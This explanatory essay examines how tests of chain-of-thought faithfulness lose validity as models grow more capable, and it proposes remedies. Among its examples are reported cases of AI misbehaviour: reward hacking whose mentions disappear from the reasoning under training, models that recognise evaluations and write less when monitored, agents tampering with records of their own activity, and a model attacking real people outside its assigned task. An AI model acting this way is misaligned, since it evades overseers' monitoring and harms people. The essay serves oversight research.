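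A test of that ability could easily produce an artificial jump. Suppose that a longer version of Maria's prompt contains five facts that affect the choice of drug: the infection, the allergy, her age, her kidney function and another medicine she takes. Evaluators have changed each fact in turn and confirmed that all five influence each of four models. They then ask each model to explain its choice, with a rubric that passes an explanation only if it names every cause. If a model names each cause independently with the same probability, the results are:

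| Model | Chance of naming each cause | Causes named on average | Explanations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1% |
| Second | 0.60 | 3.0 | 8% |
| Third | 0.80 | 4.0 | 33% |
| Largest | 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

The average number of causes rises fairly evenly, but the pass rate makes it look as if the ability to explain appeared in the third model. With only 20 test cases, the smallest model would pass none of them about 81% of the time.

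*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for an apparent jump in performance among 19 models on multi-step problems. One set of problems ended with a simple division, which researchers don't usually consider an emergent ability. The paper proposes that small models fail because errors accumulate over the steps, but it leaves open whether splitting the problems further would show steady progress throughout.

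Giving partial credit for each cause would remove the artificial jump in Maria's case, but a model could then get full marks by listing every fact in the prompt. To prevent this, evaluators would have to count false causes too. They would also need to recognise paraphrased causes.

An average can also hide a real jump. An average of 2.5 causes per explanation could mean that every explanation names two or three, or that half name all five and the other half name none. The pass rate is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second. Evaluators can tell the cases apart by looking at the scores of individual explanations. If explanations change from naming no causes to naming all five, with few in between, the rubric did not create the jump.

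### Explaining an output and explaining an ability

Suppose a model correctly adds 347 and 285, and its written explanation is that it added the units, carried the 1 and continued to the left. Even if this is exactly what the model did, it doesn't explain why a smaller model of the same kind cannot add. Researchers explain an output by studying how it depends on the prompt when the model is fixed, but they explain an ability by studying how success on a fixed task depends on the model's size, architecture, training data or stage of training.

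Removal tests and hint tests address only the first kind of explanation. Deleting "285" from the prompt shows that the model used the number, but not where it learned to add. Testing an explanation of where the ability came from requires other methods, such as training a model without certain texts or comparing versions saved during training. The attention patterns in the Pythia models are a partial explanation of this kind. They show what changed when the ability appeared, but not why it appeared early in one training run and late in another.

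This is one reason why surveys of explainable AI treat emergent abilities as a separate difficulty. In their 2023 survey, Haiyan Zhao and colleagues ask which architectures and which parts of the training data produce these abilities, and how large a model has to be. They also ask whether some of the abilities result from contamination, meaning that the test questions were already in the training data. A model that remembers the answer to an exam question can still write a sensible derivation of it, and a reader would have no reason to suspect memorisation. Companies often keep their training data secret, which makes such questions hard for outsiders to investigate. Atakishiyev and colleagues add that not knowing how models acquire these abilities makes it harder to find and correct the models' faults.

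Explanations are also hard to evaluate because there is no reference explanation to compare them with. Palikhe and colleagues list missing ground truth and emergent abilities as a single challenge. An engineer can check an explanation of how a pocket calculator adds against its design, but nobody chose the method a language model uses, and it may differ from the one taught in schools.

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer if they design the task themselves. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, each output bit depended on three input bits that the researchers had chosen from 16, so they knew which positions a successful model should attend to. The model learned the output bits in separate jumps, and each jump they examined matched a shift of attention to the right positions. When they steered attention to those positions from the start, the model learned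 almost at once. They note that ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern, so the same comparison isn't possible for most abilities people want explained.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues recommend studying models throughout training as well as at the end. They cite Angelica Chen and colleagues, who found a short period of training in which some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words. This change was critical to the model's grammatical ability, and the loss fell steeply at the same time. Studying only the finished model could have revealed those heads, but not the order in which the changes happened.

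If exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.60 between two models because accuracy per token rose from 0.80 to 0.95, there may be no new mechanism to find. Researchers who look for one could mistake an unrelated difference between the models for the cause.

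## How new capabilities undermine fixed tests of explanations

Evaluators usually run a fixed protocol, with the same inputs, procedures and scoring rules for every model, so they can compare results. The comparison is sound only if a score means the same thing for each model. A protocol that separates faithful from unfaithful explanations on one model may measure something else on a more capable one.

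Probabilities make the claim exact. Suppose evaluators cut off a model's chain of thought and treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The value of this sign depends on a ratio:

$$\text{strength of the sign} = \frac{P(\text{unchanged answer} \mid \text{unfaithful reasoning})}{P(\text{unchanged answer} \mid \text{faithful reasoning})}$$

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
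| Unchanged when the reasoning is unfaithful | 80% | 84% |
| Unchanged when the reasoning is faithful | 10% | 70% |
| Strength of the sign | 8 | 1.2 |

If half of all chains of thought are unfaithful, an unchanged answer raises the probability that a given chain is unfaithful to 89% for the older model but only to 55% for the newer one. A new capability harms the test only if it changes how strongly an unchanged answer indicates unfaithfulness. Learning to solve the task without writing anything down would change this, but learning Portuguese probably wouldn't.

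Direct evidence that new capabilities undermine a test would come from running it on weaker and stronger models whose explanations are already known to be true or false. Zaman and Srivastava came closest by comparing two sizes of Qwen. Their paraphrasing metric became more reliable on one task and much less reliable on another. Most other evidence is indirect. It shows that newer models have a relevant capability or that scores vary with the model, but not how much less valid a test has become.

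### When a model no longer needs to write its reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues asked Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters the same questions with and without written reasoning. They took a changed answer as a sign that the model relied on the reasoning. The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of eight question sets, and more often than models of any other size on six. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, probably because they weren't capable enough to use it.

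Lanham and colleagues also had the models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and models of a given size were more likely to do so on easier sums. The researchers concluded that only models of a certain capability level, "but no higher", seem to reason faithfully on a given task. They suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful explanations matter.

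Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to such tests applies here too. In one example, the largest model added 264 and 964 by splitting 964 into 900 and 64. Even if the model can get the answer without writing these steps, the steps may still describe the method it uses.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of openly available models. In the Llama 2 family, larger models again appeared less faithful. Some weak models also appeared unfaithful, but only because they kept choosing the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the answer options and computed

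$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers that stay the same when reasoning is added}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled}}$$

The normalised score had a strong correlation with accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), compared with an $R^2$ of only 0.025 for the original score. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that it measures faithfulness. Part of the correlation follows from the formula, as three imaginary models show on questions with four options:

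| Model | Same answer with reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always answers correctly | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The model that always answers correctly gets the worst possible score, even if every word of its reasoning is true.

Newer models can solve much harder problems without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model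 lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in initial training and to some changes in architecture, so the ability will probably keep growing.

Lanham and colleagues' model relied on its reasoning most when answering algebra problems. GPT-6 Astra could probably answer nearly all of those problems without writing out any reasoning, so cutting its reasoning short would rarely change the answer, and the reasoning would appear almost completely unfaithful. This is an inference, because the institute measured the ability but not its effect on a truncation test.

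### Why larger models look better on other tests

Other tests favour larger models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the text to describe how the model reached its answer. An explanation written after the answer can only have explanatory faithfulness. A large model may therefore depend less on its written reasoning than a small one does and still describe its decisions more accurately.

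Siegel and colleagues used the inserted-word test, in which an explanation should mention a word that changed the answer. They point out that a model can get a perfect score by copying the whole input into every explanation. A wordy model has the same advantage to a lesser degree. Suppose evaluators insert 1,000 words, of which 100 change the answer:

| | Brief model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
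| Mentions of the 100 words that changed the answer | 30 | 90 |
| Mentions of the 900 words that didn't | 45 | 810 |
| Original score | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between effect and mention | 0.28 | 0 |

The wordy model mentions 90% of the inserted words whether or not they matter, so its explanations don't show which ones did. If a new model writes longer explanations, the original score will rise. The correlation, which Siegel and colleagues call the phi-CCT, corrects for this, but it also depends on how many insertions change the answer. If half of them did, the brief model's correlation would rise from 0.28 to 0.33, even if its rates of mentioning words that change the answer and words that don't both stayed the same.

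Their other measure, F-AUROC, avoids this problem. The evaluator asks for explanations at several levels of detail and, for each level, plots the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the model is no more likely to mention influential words than other words, and 1 if it can mention all the influential words and no others.

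Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Within each model family, larger models did better on all the metrics, but even the largest made clear errors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building" in a description of an older man sweeping the ground, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%) on whether he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the colour.

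*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also finds a strong effect of model size. It tests explanations in which a model rewrites the input in a way that should change its own answer. Faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size, after controlling for dataset, model family and prompt. The odds of a faithful explanation roughly doubled each time, which would take a model from 50% to 67% after one doubling in size and to 80% after two. Some of this gain may come from better writing. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" in a film review will probably reverse the model's own verdict, but it would also reverse almost any other model's, so success doesn't require much self-knowledge.

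In Young's hint tests of 12 reasoning models, the number of active parameters explained only 7% of the variation in acknowledgement rates ($R^2 = 0.07$). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) likewise reports that stronger models can be more accurate and still produce a substantial share of unfaithful chains of thought. Whether faithfulness improves with scale therefore depends on the test, so a trend found with one test can't be assumed to hold on another.

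### When a model recognises the test

A hint test relies on the model treating the hint much as it would treat the same remark from a user, but this assumption is now doubtful. UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

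Recognising a test may not change a model's result, but if it does, the result could move in either direction. A model that suspects a trap might ignore the hint, so its answer doesn't switch and the evaluator leaves the transcript out of the acknowledgement rate. It might follow the hint and mention it because an evaluator would want to see that. It might also treat the hint as part of the exercise and use it without comment.

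Suppose 200 answers switch to the hinted option, and the model recognises the test in 192 of these cases. It acknowledges the hint in 154 of the 192, but in only two of the other eight. The overall acknowledgement rate is 78%, while the rate in ordinary use may be nearer 25%. Eight transcripts are too few to estimate that rate well, because two out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

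The 96% figure comes from an alignment test, so the size of the effect on hint tests is unknown. Multiple-choice questions look like an exam however researchers present them, but a model that identifies them as a test of knowledge may still use a professor's opinion as evidence. The hint test becomes unreliable if the model detects that the opinion was planted to see whether it would follow it.

Even if a model often recognises that it is being tested, that doesn't show how much the recognition affects its behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticises Anthropic for publishing how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but little about how that awareness affected its behaviour. Investigators using tools that read the model's internal states found test awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit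 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Such a link still doesn't show what the model would have done without the awareness, or whether the awareness made its behaviour better or worse.

When a model writes that it is in a test, that statement is part of the account whose truth is in question, so it is not enough reason to discard the transcript. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model that had attacked real people outside its assigned task during a security evaluation. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes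 the situation as a simulation. The same caution applies to hint tests, because an evaluator who excludes every transcript containing the words "this is a test" assumes that the words are sincere.

To adapt its reasoning to an audience, a model must also be able to control what it writes. The institute tested this by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The results don't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

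Evaluators can miss a new ability altogether. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its chain of thought than any later model. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring such control did not exist yet. Any hint test of that model therefore relied on an unchecked assumption about this control.

### When a model can report some of its internal states

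Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves assumes that a model has no access to its own workings. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments that tested this assumption. The researchers recorded a model's activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

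This worked only about 20% of the time, even at the best injection strength. But the model very rarely reported an injection when there was none, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. In the cases counted as successes, the model also reported an injection before it named the concept. If it had written "shouting" first, it could have inferred from its own text that something was odd, without any access to its activations.

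Another experiment bears directly on tests that alter a model's text. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's judgement of what it had intended therefore depended partly on its internal state.

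The added-mistake test works only if the model treats an altered sentence as its own reasoning. A model that can tell the sentence isn't its own may discard it and keep its answer. It would then appear to ignore its reasoning, even if it relies heavily on reasoning it recognises as its own. No one has shown that this happens often, and a model that only noticed the mistake would behave the same way.

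There are good reasons not to call these results introspection in any broad sense. Injecting a pattern is an artificial disturbance, and a model that detects it may be unable to detect the ordinary causes of its answers. Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the main experiment later in 2025 with the small model Llama 3.1 8B and also found a success rate of about 20%. Performance dropped drastically when they reworded the question or made it multiple-choice. The model was better at judging an injection's strength than at identifying its content. These results are evidence of a narrow and fragile ability, and evidence against the idea that only the largest models have it.

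If a model can report some causes of its answers but not others, its score on a fixed test depends on which causes the evaluator plants. A high score on a test that plants a professor's opinion would then be no reason to trust the model's account of other causes, such as a preference for long answers.

### When training changes the text

A test can also lose its validity because training has changed how a model writes. The clearest example involves reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng quotes:

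| Change over the course of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If there were 100 hacks at the start and their number also rose by 26%, the model would have failed to mention about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the final 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the 61% fall in hacking-related terms would be mostly a change in vocabulary. Someone who counted those terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half when it had risen by about a quarter.

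In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google cites this episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Removing the penalty may not be enough. OpenAI reports that a model can also get better at controlling what it writes through ordinary reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, or through training on text from other models. A model with more control doesn't necessarily conceal more. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. Even so, a keyword search that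 worked on an earlier version needs checking after each round of training, because the model may describe the same shortcut in other words or not mention it at all.

### Whether these are ordinary problems of measurement

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. School tests become too easy for older pupils, and people in psychology experiments guess what the experimenter wants. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, take a similar view of AI evaluation in general. They argue that a score is always an inference about a hidden ability, and that evaluators need to say what they assume about how the ability produces the score. The simplest theory in educational testing is

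$$\text{score} = \text{true score} + \text{random error}$$

where the errors average zero and have nothing to do with ability. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this, because wording, settings and context shift their scores in a consistent direction. For tests of explanations, a version of their equation would be

$$\text{score} = \text{faithfulness} + \text{effect of other capabilities} + \text{effect of context} + \text{random error}$$

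More questions reduce the random error but leave the other two effects in place.

One of the theories they list separates "slips", in which someone with the necessary skill fails, from "guesses", in which someone without it succeeds. Suppose 40% of a model's explanations draw on real self-knowledge, and 90% of these pass a test. If 5% of the others pass, the overall pass rate is 39%. A more capable model might know more about how language models behave, so that 50% of its explanations that don't draw on self-knowledge are convincing enough to pass. Its overall pass rate would be 66%, although its self-knowledge is no better.

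These problems are of a familiar kind, and familiar methods help with them, but they are harder to notice in tests of explanations. When an arithmetic test becomes too easy, scores approach 100% and the reason is obvious. A truncation test that has become too easy produces scores near zero, which look like a finding about the model's honesty. There is usually no independent record of the model's reasons that would reveal the mistake. Without one, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, it is also unclear how much weight each of their tests deserves.

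### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is to state what a test assumes about the model and check it each time. Jo and Wilson offer an "Evaluation Card" for recording such assumptions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, would also have evaluators record the model's exact version, settings, tools and computing budget, since a score applies only to that combination. For tests of explanations, the entries might look like this:

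| Test | Assumption | Check on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated or altered reasoning | The model needs written reasoning for the task | Accuracy is much lower without it |
| Planted hint | The model doesn't treat the hint as bait | The acknowledgement rate is similar in realistic and test-like prompts |
| Inserted word | Long explanations don't earn a better score | The model mentions influential words more often than others |
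| Keyword search | The model still uses the same vocabulary | Inspection of its actions finds few unmentioned shortcuts |

Passing a check doesn't prove the assumption. A model's acknowledgement rates on realistic and test-like prompts may match only because it recognises both as tests.

If a model fails the first check, the evaluator can make the task harder. Suppose an older model adds 16 numbers correctly 20% of the time without written working, while a newer one manages 90%. The evaluator can lengthen the sums until the newer model also succeeds only 20% of the time without working, then damage its reasoning as before. This restores a fair comparison of how much the two models rely on written reasoning when they need it, but it doesn't cover the short, easy questions that make up much of ordinary use. That gap matters less for safety monitoring, because UK AISI still considers monitoring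 useful for harmful behaviour that requires long reasoning.

The most demanding remedy is to revalidate the test on each new model, using behaviour whose cause the evaluator has planted. An evaluator could train a copy of the model to recommend azithromycin to every patient over 60, then vary the patients' ages and allergies to confirm that age alone determines the recommendation. A sound test should then score the true explanation, "because she is over 60", above a false one, such as "because she is allergic to penicillin". Only this remedy directly checks whether a score still tracks faithfulness. But the copy differs somewhat from the model that people use, and one simple rule may be much easier to detect than the many weak influences on a normal answer. A model might also recognise such an odd rule as part of an experiment.

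Evaluators need enough cases to notice a decline. If a test scores the true explanation higher in 85 of 100 pairs on the old model and 78 of 100 on the new one, the drop of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11. With 1,000 pairs per model, the margin would be about 3.

The wording of a test adds more uncertainty, and Jo and Wilson point out that most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question. Suppose an evaluator words a hint in five ways, collects 200 transcripts for each, and gets acknowledgement rates of 20%, 35%, 45%, 60% and 65%. Treating all 1,000 transcripts as independent gives an average of 45% with a margin of error of 3 points. Treating the five wordings as a small sample of all possible wordings widens the margin to about 23 points, which is the right one to use for a claim about hints in general. Neither margin covers the possibility that the model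 recognised the hints as bait, so evaluators need to check their assumptions even when the margin is narrow.
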